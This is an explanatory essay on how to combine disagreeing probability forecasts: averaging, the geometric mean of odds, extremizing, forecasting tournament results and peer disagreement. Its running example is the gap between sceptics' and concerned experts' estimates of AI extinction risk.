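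Ord gives an example in which no average of the forecasts could be right. Three people, A, B and C, each receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A looks at her own card and gives C a 50% chance of winning, so A doesn't have the king. B looks at his own card and also says 50%, so he doesn't have it either. C must therefore have the king, and the right forecast is 100%, but every average of 50% and 50% is 50%.

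If forecasters start from the same prior and gather entirely separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying instead of averaging. For a yes-or-no question, this means dividing each forecaster's odds by the prior odds to find how far her evidence moved her, then multiplying the prior odds by all of these factors. The result depends heavily on the prior, as the running example shows.

| Shared prior | Result of combining 0.1% and 25% |
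|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% |
| 1% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.1% |

If both forecasters started at 0.1%, only the concerned one has learned something that changed her forecast, and everyone should move to 25%. If both started at 25%, only the sceptic has, and everyone should move to 0.1%. The two forecasts are the same in every row, so anyone combining them needs to know where each forecaster started and what she has seen since.

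## Why does averaging usually beat choosing one forecaster?

Often nobody knows what probabilities the forecasters started with or what evidence they have seen since. Someone with two different forecasts and no reason to prefer either can pick one at random or average them. Under the Brier score, the average beats the expected score of a random pick whatever the outcome, and the size of the advantage depends only on the forecasts.

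### The gain from averaging

Each forecaster's error is the error of the average plus her own distance from the average. If we square these errors and take their mean, the cross terms cancel, because the distances above and below the average add up to zero. What remains is an identity:

Brier score of the average = mean Brier score of the forecasters − mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average

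The last term measures the spread of the forecasts and doesn't depend on the outcome. In the running example, 0.1% and 25% each lie 12.45 percentage points from their average of 12.55%, so the average's advantage over a random pick is 0.1245², or 0.0155.

On a single yes-or-no question, the better forecaster beats the average unless the forecasts are identical, because the outcome counts as 0 or 1 and one forecaster is always closer to it than the average. If the catastrophe happens, the concerned forecaster scores 0.563 and the average 0.765. If it doesn't, the sceptic scores almost zero and the average 0.016.

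Over several questions, the average can beat every individual forecaster. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them 90% and 50%, and the other gave them 50% and 90%. Each has a mean Brier score of 0.13. Averaging their forecasts gives 70% on both questions and a better score of 0.09. Each forecaster was too cautious on a different question.

In the running example, the average would have the best expected Brier score of the three forecasts if the true chance of catastrophe were between about 6.3% and 18.8%. Below that range the sceptic would do best, and above it the concerned forecaster would.

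### Bracketing and shared errors

The advantage of averaging is easiest to see with estimates of a quantity. Suppose 1,000 people attend a concert, and two observers guess 800 and 1,300. They miss by 200 and 300, or 250 on average, while the average of their guesses, 1,050, misses by only 50. The errors partly cancel because the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, who study how people combine judgments, call this bracketing.

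If the observers had guessed 1,100 and 1,300, their errors would not have cancelled, because both guesses would have been too high. The average guess of 1,200 would have missed by 200, the same as the average of their individual errors of 100 and 300. Averaging would still have reduced the squared error, from a mean of 50,000 for the two observers to 40,000, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

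Two probability forecasts can bracket the true chance of an event, though not its yes-or-no outcome. The sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts do so if the true chance of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 25%. If it is 40%, both forecasts and every number between them are too low.

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time, and three forecasters give them probabilities of 25%, 30% and 35%. The average is 30%, which is 20 points too high. Measured against the 10% rate, the forecasters' mean squared error is 0.0417, and averaging reduces it only to 0.0400. Averaging helps so little because the forecasts are close together, and people could easily mistake that agreement for a reason to be confident.

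The review chapter *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* makes the related point that independent errors are more likely to bracket the truth. The table shows how quickly correlation between errors limits the benefit of a crowd. Each entry is the share of one forecaster's mean squared error that remains after averaging. The table assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate, that none is too high or too low on average, and that every pair's errors are equally correlated.

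| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 90.1% |

If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts is hardly better than averaging ten. The errors of people who have read the same few arguments about AI may well be at least this correlated, though nobody can measure the correlation until the questions resolve.

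### The guarantee for the logarithmic score

For the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds has the matching guarantee, and its gain comes from rescaling. Before rescaling, the geometric means of the two groups' probabilities for each outcome would score exactly as well as a random pick does on average, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. But these geometric means add up to only 88.14%. Dividing both by 0.8814 raises the probability of each outcome and improves the score by −ln 0.8814, or 0.126, whichever outcome occurs. The further apart the forecasts are, the smaller the total before rescaling and the larger the gain.

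When there are only two outcomes, any forecast other than the matching pool gives one of them a lower probability than the pool does and would gain less if that outcome occurred, so no other forecast guarantees as large a gain. Neyman and Roughgarden describe this gain as an agent's profit in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. A client pays the agent according to a scoring rule. The agent, who knows nothing about the subject, hires experts and promises each a share of what the same rule would pay for that expert's forecast. If the agent submits the matching pool, the profit is the same whichever outcome occurs.

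The guarantee applies to the worst case, so another pooling method may gain more in one of the outcomes. The table compares both averages with picking one of the two forecasts at random. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Combined forecast and score | Gain if the catastrophe happens | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 12.55%, Brier | 0.0155 | 0.0155 |
| 1.8%, Brier | −0.184 | 0.031 |
| 12.55%, logarithmic | 2.07 | 0.010 |
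| 1.8%, logarithmic | 0.126 | 0.126 |

The arithmetic mean never does worse than a random pick does on average, on either the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The geometric mean of odds can do worse on the Brier score, and would here if the catastrophe happened. Even on the logarithmic score, the arithmetic mean of 12.55% would be the better forecast on average if the true chance were above about 5.6%. The geometric mean of odds is the best choice for someone who wants a guaranteed gain on the logarithmic score and has no view about which outcome is more likely, but few people who have read the forecasts are in that position.

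Neyman and Roughgarden also describe one sense in which each pool is a compromise. The forecasters' average loss from stating their own numbers would be smaller if the pooled number were the true chance than if any other number were.

### Why people undervalue averaging

Many people expect averaging to do no better than the typical forecaster. Larrick and Soll's *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* reports four experiments on this belief. In the first three, participants reasoned from summaries of judges' accuracy, from specific estimates, or about averaging in general, and the mistake was common in all three. It was less common when the judges' estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth more often, or when participants assumed that they did. In the second experiment, it was also less common when this pattern was easier to see.

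In their fourth experiment, Larrick and Soll traced the mistake partly to faulty rules of inference and partly to difficulty working through the possible cases. In the concert example, someone who sees errors of 200 and 300 may conclude that a compromise must miss by 250, without noticing that one guess was too low and the other too high. Larrick and Soll add that people may have few chances to learn otherwise. Someone who follows one adviser usually has no reason to work out later how the average would have done.

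People are also less willing to average when one of the estimates is their own. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which participants averaged other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. The researchers compared two explanations, that people have better access to their own reasons and that they overrate their own ability, but neither adequately accounted for the result.

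### A large test of crowd forecasts

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research branch of the US intelligence community. A typical question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. The organisers randomly assigned most participants to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. After each year, they invited the most accurate 2% to work together as superforecasters.

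Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used four years of this data in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* to estimate how averaging helps. For yes-or-no questions that had been open for at most 180 days, they separated inaccuracy into noise (random error), bias (a systematic tendency to be too high or too low) and missing information. When untrained individuals made forecasts 30 days before a question resolved, averaging their probabilities reduced noise enough to improve the expected Brier score by about 0.07. Averaging also increased bias and lost some information, which together worsened the score by about 0.02, leaving a net improvement of about 0.05.

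A small group was enough for most of this gain. When Satopää and colleagues drew random groups of 5 to 75 untrained forecasters, the larger groups did only slightly better. Adding forecasters reduced noise a little further but did not correct the average's bias toward 50%.

Other methods also beat simple averaging for ordinary forecasters. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment in the same tournament with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. Some participants traded contracts in prediction markets. Each contract paid out if an event happened, and its price served as the forecast. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities in both seasons. But team forecasts beat the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the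 result for past miscalibration.

For superforecasters, by contrast, Satopää and colleagues found little to gain from more elaborate methods, except shortly before questions resolved. They infer that superforecasters had already shared most of the useful information, so their remaining disagreements were mainly noise. Averaging works best under that condition. It is less clear that noise explains the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group, whose odds differed by a factor of 333 and who continued to hold different views of how AI will develop.

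### When to follow selected forecasters

If two forecasters differ enough in skill, averaging them does worse than choosing the better one, because the average includes the worse forecaster's errors. Suppose their errors about the true chance are uncorrelated and neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. Their average then beats the better forecaster as long as the other's mean squared error is less than three times as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to about 1.7 times.

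To beat the average by choosing one forecaster, we also have to know who is better. If one forecaster's mean squared error is four times the other's and their errors are uncorrelated, following the better one beats averaging. But we must pick correctly at least 92% of the time to do as well as the average, because the wrong choice has four times the mean squared error of the right one.

The Good Judgment Project shows that past results can identify such differences. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that the organisers chose 60 people for their accuracy in the first year and placed them in five teams for the second. If luck had produced their first-year results, their advantage should have shrunk, but it did not. The table gives mean individual scores in the second year on a version of the Brier score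 that runs from 0 to 2, where a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what it would on the 0-to-1 version.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On the usual scale, where lower is better, the median score is about 0.20 for untrained individuals and about 0.10 for superforecasters. If averaging improved the untrained individuals' score by 0.05, to about 0.15, the crowd's average would still be worse than a typical superforecaster's own forecast. This comparison is rough because the two papers cover different sets of questions, and part of the superforecasters' advantage came from working with one another.

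Selection and averaging also work together. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd prediction systems*, found that small, elite crowds outperformed larger, less selective ones. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a similar strategy from Soll, Larrick and a colleague, which is to rank people by past performance and average only the top judges' estimates. Soll intends this for choosing from a pool of perhaps 30 to 100 people.

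The measure used to judge forecasters also matters. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* tested a method that gave weight to people whose forecasts had improved the crowd's accuracy. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this method beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. A slightly less accurate forecaster who corrects an error the others share may improve the average more than an accurate one who always agrees with the rest.

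Learning good weights takes many resolved questions. It is harder with the geometric mean of odds, because one forecaster's tiny probability for an event that happens can make the combined score very poor. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* proves that no method can guarantee good results if forecasters may be arbitrarily wrong in this way. If they are calibrated, there is a method whose total shortfall against the best fixed weights grows little faster than the square root of the number of questions, so the shortfall per question shrinks. The result still holds if forecasters understate probabilities by no more than some fixed factor.

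To select the best forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) would, with enough resources, start with thousands of people, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the top 2% would be three people, and only 38 of the questions have resolved. The tournament's superforecasters had already passed a similar selection, but mostly on short-term questions. Anyone who prefers their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 to the domain experts' is therefore assuming that their skill carries over to a question about the rest of the century.

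## When is an average less confident than the evidence warrants?

Even when forecasters are excellent, their average forecast can be too cautious. Suppose two people start by giving an event a 50% chance. Each then finds evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, and raises her forecast to 80%. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds and the median of these forecasts are all 80%. But if the two found different evidence, someone who had both pieces would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 1 by four twice, giving 16 to 1, or about 94%.

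This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the event happens, learning one piece wouldn't help us predict the other. If both people had read the same report, they would know no more together than either knew alone, and 80% would be right. If five people had each reached 80% from independent evidence, the right answer would be 99.9%.

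Extremizing tries to restore the lost confidence by moving the combined forecast further from a reference point, usually 50%. The most common formula turns a probability *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

which multiplies its log odds by the factor *a*. A factor above 1 moves the forecast toward 0% or 100%, and a factor below 1 moves it toward 50%. In the example with two people, a factor of 2 turns 80% into 94%, because doubling the average of two log odds gives their sum.

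### Two causes of lost confidence

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain why averages tend to be too close to 50%. They had found that extremizing improved combined forecasts of international events, and at first they attributed this to the limits of the probability scale. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 percentage points but too low by as much as 90. Random errors therefore pull the arithmetic mean toward 50%.

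Suppose the right odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. One forecaster's odds are nine times too low, so she says 50%. Another says 90%. A third has odds that are nine times too high and says 98.8%. The errors balance in log odds, but the arithmetic mean of the three probabilities is only 79.6%. The median and the geometric mean of odds both give 90%.

If this were the only cause, the median would need no correction, but extremizing improved it too. That led Baron and colleagues to a second cause. Forecasters know they are missing information, so they sensibly hold back. Someone whose evidence points strongly one way may still say only 60%, because other facts could change her mind. Her caution makes her own forecast better. But the group may together hold most of the information that each member was allowing for, and averaging keeps everyone's caution. If ten people started at 50% and each reached 60%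 from independent evidence, their combined evidence would support 98%.

This second cause affects the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds alike, so comparing these averages can help separate it from random error. If a large group's median forecasts score best after we double their log odds, then in Baron and colleagues' model the forecasters stated about half the log odds that their combined information supported. If the arithmetic mean needs a larger factor than the median, the difference comes from random error. The model also predicts that groups with more expertise will hold back less.

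Neither cause requires forecasters to have a psychological bias toward 50%. Baron and colleagues point out that the known biases are mostly toward overconfidence, which could cancel or reverse the effect. They also found cases in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the individual forecasts were much too extreme.

### Why calibrated forecasters can have an uncalibrated average

Even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated, any weighted average of their forecasts is underconfident unless the forecasts are always identical. This is a theorem by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), as summarised in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014).

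Suppose two people forecast 1,000 events, half of which will happen. For each event, each person sees her own independent evidence and gives a probability of either 80% or 20%. The average of their forecasts is underconfident, even though both people are calibrated.

| Their two forecasts | Average | Number of events | Number that happen | Share that happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 340 | 320 | 94% |
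| 80% and 20% | 50% | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 20% | 340 | 20 | 6% |

Averaging still improves the Brier score here, from 0.160 for either forecaster alone to 0.131. Replacing the averages of 80% and 20% with 94% and 6% improves it further, to 0.118.

In general, the average of two calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if the forecasters always agree. To prove this, let *Y* be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and let *q* be the average of two calibrated forecasts, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Because the forecasters are calibrated, the mean of *Y* × *p*₁ over many events equals the mean of *p*₁², and the same is true of *p*₂. The mean of *Y* × *q* is therefore halfway between the mean of *p*₁² and the mean of *p*₂². If *q* were calibrated, the mean of *Y* × *q* would also equal the mean of *q*². But the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares unless the two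 numbers are equal, so both can hold only if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are always equal.

Switching to another kind of average doesn't solve the problem. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, by Powell, Satopää and colleagues, reports that Satopää (2021) extended the result to every method whose answer always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

The theorem depends on the forecasters being calibrated. If each person in the example said 94% when their own evidence supported only 80%, their average would be right whenever they both said 94%, and extremizing would make it worse. Anyone who extremizes therefore assumes that the individual forecasts were not already overconfident.

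### Why 50% can be the wrong reference point

Averaging pulls calibrated forecasts toward the share of events that happen. That share was 50% in the example, but it is far lower for rare events. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is closer to 50% than a 30% forecast, but it is bolder because it is further from 10%. The paper therefore defines extremizing as moving the average further from the prior while keeping it on the same side.

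Correcting an average by moving it away from 50%, instead of away from the forecasters' prior, can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters share a prior of 1% and each reaches 10% from independent evidence. Each has seen evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the prior odds by 121, which gives 121:99, or 55%. But the standard formula moves the average away from 50%, so doubling the log odds lowers it from 10% to 1.2%, even though both forecasters found evidence that the event is more likely than they thought.

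Lichtendahl and colleagues explain that the correct calculation counts the shared prior only once, although both forecasts include it. A prior of 50% has log odds of zero, so counting it twice makes no difference.

In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla tested which reference point to extremize from, using 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. He took the extremizing factor from a theoretical result by Neyman and Roughgarden, in which it approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows. About 36% of the questions had resolved as yes, so he tried moving the geometric mean of odds away from 36% as well as from 50%. The two methods can move a forecast in opposite directions. With a factor of 1.73, a combined forecast of 45% falls to 41% when moved away from 50%, but rises to 52% when moved away from 36%.

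| Combined forecast, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Moved away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Moved away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Changing the reference point improved the Brier score about as much as extremizing from 50% had. But Sevilla knew the 36% only because the questions had already resolved, and he recommends this version only where the share of yes answers is fairly constant over time. Extremizing can also make forecasts worse, as it did on the numerical AI questions that the Metaculus crowd got most wrong, where the crowd was already overconfident.

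The factor of 1.73 also has limits. Neyman explains in a comment that it gives the best guarantee when an opponent spreads information among the forecasters to make the method fail. The opponent is restricted to cases where, roughly, each additional forecaster adds less new information than the one before. Ord's example with the jack, queen and king breaks this condition, because neither of the first two players' cards identifies the winner but together they do. Neyman and Roughgarden also designed their method for estimates of quantities, but Sevilla applied it to log odds. Neyman thinks the factor should ultimately come from data.

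### What this means for low estimates of AI risk

There is no base rate for human extinction caused by advanced AI. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence each give it a 3% chance by 2100, the domain experts' median in the 2022 tournament. As in the running example, the probability their combined evidence supports depends on the prior they share.

| Shared prior | What the two forecasts of 3% support together |
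|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% |
| 1% | 8.7% |
| 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.85% |
| 50% | 0.10% |

In the first row, both forecasters have seen alarming evidence that multiplied their odds by 31. In the last two rows, both have seen reassuring evidence. Extremizing away from 50% with a factor of 2 always gives the result in the last row. Someone who uses it to lower an estimate of AI risk therefore assumes that the forecasters began at even odds and were reassured by what they learned, though few sceptics would describe their own reasoning that way.

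The prior is part of the disagreement. Someone who starts from the history of technology, in which no invention has yet wiped out humanity, will choose a very low prior. Someone who starts by asking what happens when a more capable species arrives may choose a much higher one. If two forecasters don't share a prior, the table doesn't apply to them, and we can't extremize their average until we have settled their disagreement about the prior.

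A reader of Sevilla's post suggested using a group's earlier forecast on the same question as a reference point. The reader's other suggestion was to ask well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and do little research, and treat their answer as the experts' prior. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were that prior, two experts with independent evidence who each forecast 3% would together support about 20%. But the superforecasters are a poor source for this prior because they had debated the risks with the experts, so their median already reflected some of the experts' evidence.

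### How shared evidence reduces or reverses the correction

People who forecast AI have often read the same papers and heard the same arguments. Using loans as an example, Lichtendahl and colleagues examine what happens when experts share some evidence that the person combining their forecasts has not seen.

Suppose we want to know how likely a borrower is to default, and at first we consider every default rate equally likely. This gives a prior of 50%. Two experts start from this prior, and each sees what happened to two earlier loans. Under Bayes' rule, each expert's new estimate is the number of defaults seen plus one, divided by the number of loans seen plus two. An expert who saw two defaults therefore says 3/4, or 75%, and an expert who saw one says 2/4, or 50%.

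The experts may have seen four different loans, or three, with one seen by both. In this example, the person combining the forecasts knows which is the case and can work out the rest. If one expert says 75%, both of her loans defaulted, so any shared loan also defaulted.

| Experts' forecasts | Average | Right answer with four different loans | Right answer with one shared loan |
|---|---|---|---|
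| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83.3% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 60% |

When all the loans are different, the right answer is further from 50% than the average in both rows. When the experts share one loan, that gap is smaller in the first row, and in the second row the right answer of 60% is closer to 50% than the average is. The experts in the second row have seen only two defaults and one repayment between them, but the average counts the shared default twice.

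The reversal disappears if we measure from 67% instead of 50%. Our estimate would have been 67% if we had known about the shared default before hearing from the experts. Both right answers, 80% and 60%, are further from 67% than the corresponding averages are. So shared evidence changes the point from which we should extremize. For forecasts about AI, that point would be the probability that the publicly known arguments support on their own, which is one of the things forecasters dispute.

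The example also shows that even independent observations can justify only a small correction. Multiplying the odds, as in the opening example, would turn two forecasts of 75% into 90% instead of 83.3%. That would be too high because the loans are evidence about this borrower only through the general default rate, and four loans leave that rate very uncertain. Much of the evidence about AI risk is similarly indirect. For example, experiments on current systems may show how hard such systems are to control in general without showing much about a particular future system.

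Lichtendahl and colleagues also give a formula for equally well-informed experts whose evidence is correlated. For *k* experts with a correlation of ρ between any two, the combined estimate should be *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) times as far from the prior as the experts' average. These distances are on a scale of evidence strength, so the numbers below are only rough guides to the factor for log odds.

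| Correlation between experts' evidence | 2 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

A hundred experts justify a very large correction if there is no correlation between them, but almost none if the correlation is 0.9. At 0.9, even a thousand experts would justify little more. The participants in the 2022 tournament discussed the questions in groups before giving their final forecasts, so they probably belong nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

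The spread of the forecasts gives some indication of how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model experts who each see part of a pool of information, and compare various averages of their forecasts with the forecast of someone who knows everything the group knows. The more information the experts hold in total, and the more it differs between them, the more extremizing is likely to be needed. In their model, which starts from a 50% prior, some extremizing is more likely to help than to harm unless all the forecasts are the same. Neyman also suspects that we should extremize less when forecasts are close together, because the forecasters probably know the same things.

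These models assume that people disagree only because they have seen different evidence. That assumption poorly fits the sceptics and the concerned group in the running example, who could all read the same published arguments and still disagreed. If the groups started from different priors, or drew different conclusions from the same facts, a wide spread in their forecasts doesn't show that there is unused evidence to add up, so it is no reason to extremize.

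### How much extremizing geopolitical forecasts needed

When many questions have resolved, we can estimate the best factor from the results. Powell and colleagues did this with 462 questions from the Good Judgment Project, each answered by about 500 people on average. About 20% of the events happened. They fitted each method to nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every question.

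| Method | Factor applied to the log odds of the mean | Mean Brier score | Forecasts on the correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.098 | 91% |
| Extremized mean | about 3.4 | 0.061 | 91% |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | about 4.8 | 0.046 | 95% |

A factor of 3.4 is a large correction, which on its own turns an average of 30% into about 5%. It worked because the crowd was usually right about which outcome was more likely but not confident enough. The more accurate methods also made some of the largest individual errors, since an extremized forecast scores very badly when the outcome it favors doesn't happen.

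The skew-adjusted method is meant to avoid some of those errors by accounting for a minority that disagrees strongly with everyone else. Ordinary extremizing uses only the mean, so it treats a crowd united around 30% the same as one in which most people say 20% and a few say 95%. The second crowd's forecasts have a long tail, or skew, toward high probabilities. Powell and colleagues measure how much more skewed the forecasts are than a standard bell-like curve on the probability scale with the same mean and spread. They then add a term to the log odds that moves the combined forecast toward the minority or away from it, depending on which worked better on past questions.

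In the Good Judgment Project, moving toward the minority worked better. Powell and colleagues suggest that decisive evidence is often hard to find, so only a few people have it. Allowing for such a minority also made it safe to use the larger factor of 4.8 when there wasn't one. The method helped less on 500 general-knowledge statements, where it reduced the mean Brier score of the extremized forecasts from 0.107 to 0.098.

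Surveys of AI researchers also have a long tail of high forecasts, so a method trained on geopolitical questions might raise the combined estimate. But it would do so because well-informed minorities had been right about matters like elections and treaties, and no resolved question shows whether the people most worried about AI are similarly well informed.

The factor of 3.4 is no easier to transfer. Applying it to the running example's arithmetic mean of 12.55% gives about 0.14%, close to the sceptics' original forecast. This would settle almost the whole dispute in the sceptics' favour without any evidence about AI. Even among questions that resolve, the best factor varies widely. On Metaculus, Sevilla found that about 1.6 worked best for the arithmetic mean, less than half the figure from the Good Judgment Project.

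### What AI forecasting systems show

AI systems now make forecasts, and they answer enough questions for people to measure and correct their errors. Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments for these systems, applied Platt scaling to their forecasts from the first half of 2025. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a fitted factor and can also add a constant. It improved the mean Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

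An improvement from Platt scaling doesn't by itself show which way the forecasts moved. The method moves forecasts away from 50% if the fitted factor is above 1 and toward 50% if it is below 1, while the fitted constant can raise or lower all of them. Other evidence suggests that bots' forecasts mostly needed to be more extreme. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, professional forecasters were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%.

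One system from 2025 averaged ten forecasts from a language model and always made the result more extreme, using a factor of 1.73 that its developers had fixed in advance. This correction improved its Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108 on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. The superforecasters' median forecasts on the same test also scored best when extremized, with a factor of 1.72. The model's written reasoning shows some of its caution. When asked whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive, it calculated a chance above 99%, listed several remote possibilities and answered 97%.

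Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Changing a forecast near 0% or 100% hardly affects the Brier score. Correctly moving from 99.5% to 99.9%, for example, improves it by about 0.00002. These results are therefore good evidence that a bot's 70% should often be higher, but almost no evidence about whether a forecast of 1% should be 0.1%, which is the kind of difference that matters in forecasts of extinction.

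The correction may also go out of date as the systems improve. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20 points on the site's head-to-head score. When Metaculus repeated the comparison between January and April 2026, with ten professionals and 99 questions, the professionals led by only 1.25 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Teams of up to ten of the best bots performed similarly, but much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

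In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, 38% of the prizewinners limited how extreme their bots' forecasts could be by setting a minimum and maximum. The share was 47% among the top fifteen and 29% in the lower half of the winners. This is only a correlation, since caps weren't assigned at random and the makers of better bots may have been more careful in other ways.

Capping and extremizing can work together because they affect different parts of the scale. A bot can raise its 70% forecasts to 81% and still cap all forecasts at 98%. The cap limits the damage from mistakes such as misreading a question or relying on old news. Under the logarithmic score, moving from 98% to 99.9% gains 0.019 if the event happens and loses 3.0 if it doesn't. The move therefore improves the expected score only if such forecasts fail less than about once in 157 times, and a bot that misreads one question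 in a hundred may fail more often than that.

Similar caution applies to very low forecasts of AI risk, since people can also misjudge a question or rely on a faulty model. But the size of a cap must be based on how often confident forecasts of the same kind have failed. A minimum of 2% might suit a bot that answers hundreds of questions about car deliveries and stock-market listings. In the running example, it would raise the sceptics' forecast from 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold increase based on errors on questions unrelated to AI.

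## Should people who disagree about AI move toward each other?

In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton gave two estimates of the existential threat from AI in a single answer to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. His own estimate was above 50%, but he said he doesn't give that figure because other people think the risk is lower. After taking account of the opinions of everybody he knows, he settled on 10 to 20%.

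Later accounts often give only one of Hinton's two numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the figure above 50%. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gives 10 to 20% as Hinton's estimate of the chance of human extinction within three decades.

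The first number is Hinton's own reading of the evidence, and the second is what he believes once he also counts other people's opinions as evidence. In the earlier examples an outsider did the averaging, but here Hinton averaged his own estimate with other people's, which cut it by more than half. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether people who disagree should do this.

### The case for giving a peer equal weight

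In David Christensen's best-known example, from 2007, five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and you are confident. A friend who is as good at mental arithmetic as you are looks at the same bill and is just as confident that the answer is $45. Christensen thinks you should become much less sure of $43 and treat $45 as about equally likely.

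Adam Elga defended a general version, the equal-weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Applied to the bill, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before either of you did the sum, you thought your friend was as likely as you to get it right.
2. You both saw the same bill and took the same care.
3. You can't use your own answer to mark hers wrong, because your answer is part of what is in dispute.
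4. Nothing else suggests that she made the mistake and you didn't.
5. You should therefore think her answer as likely to be right as yours.

Elga supports the third step by asking what would happen without it. Suppose you and your friend disagree about 100 sums, and each time you think you are 70% likely to be right. You would end up believing that you were right roughly 70 times and that she was right at most 30 times. You would then conclude, without checking any answers, that you are much better at arithmetic than she is.

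Thomas Kelly rejects the third step. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), he argued that the evidence itself determines what is reasonable to believe. If the bill comes to $43 each, the person who did the sum correctly has a good reason to believe $43, and the person who made a mistake has no good reason to believe $45, even if they feel equally sure. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to the same position, so the one who reasoned badly ends up as reasonable as the one who reasoned well. Kelly later gave more weight to other people's opinions. He now counts them as evidence alongside the original evidence, and he accepts that the agreement of many independent people can outweigh one person's own reasoning.

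Kelly's argument is hard to apply, though it may be right about the bill. It allows people who have read the evidence correctly to keep their views, but people who have misread it will also think they have read it correctly. The friends can check their answers with a calculator, while people who disagree about extinction by 2100 have no similar way to find out who is right.

Christensen allows one kind of exception. If your friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can reject her answer without relying on the details of your own calculation, because anyone would agree that a share can't be larger than the total. People on both sides of the AI debate sometimes dismiss the other side's forecast as absurd in the same way, but their reasons depend on arguments that the other side rejects. A sceptic may find 25% absurd because no technology has ever come close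 to ending humanity, and a concerned forecaster may find 0.1% absurd because nobody could be so sure about something so new.

### When agreement should make both people more confident

The equal-weight view doesn't require two peers to meet at the average of their probabilities, though people often take it to. In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Kenny Easwaran and three colleagues show that learning a peer's probability can rightly move someone to a probability above or below both of their starting points.

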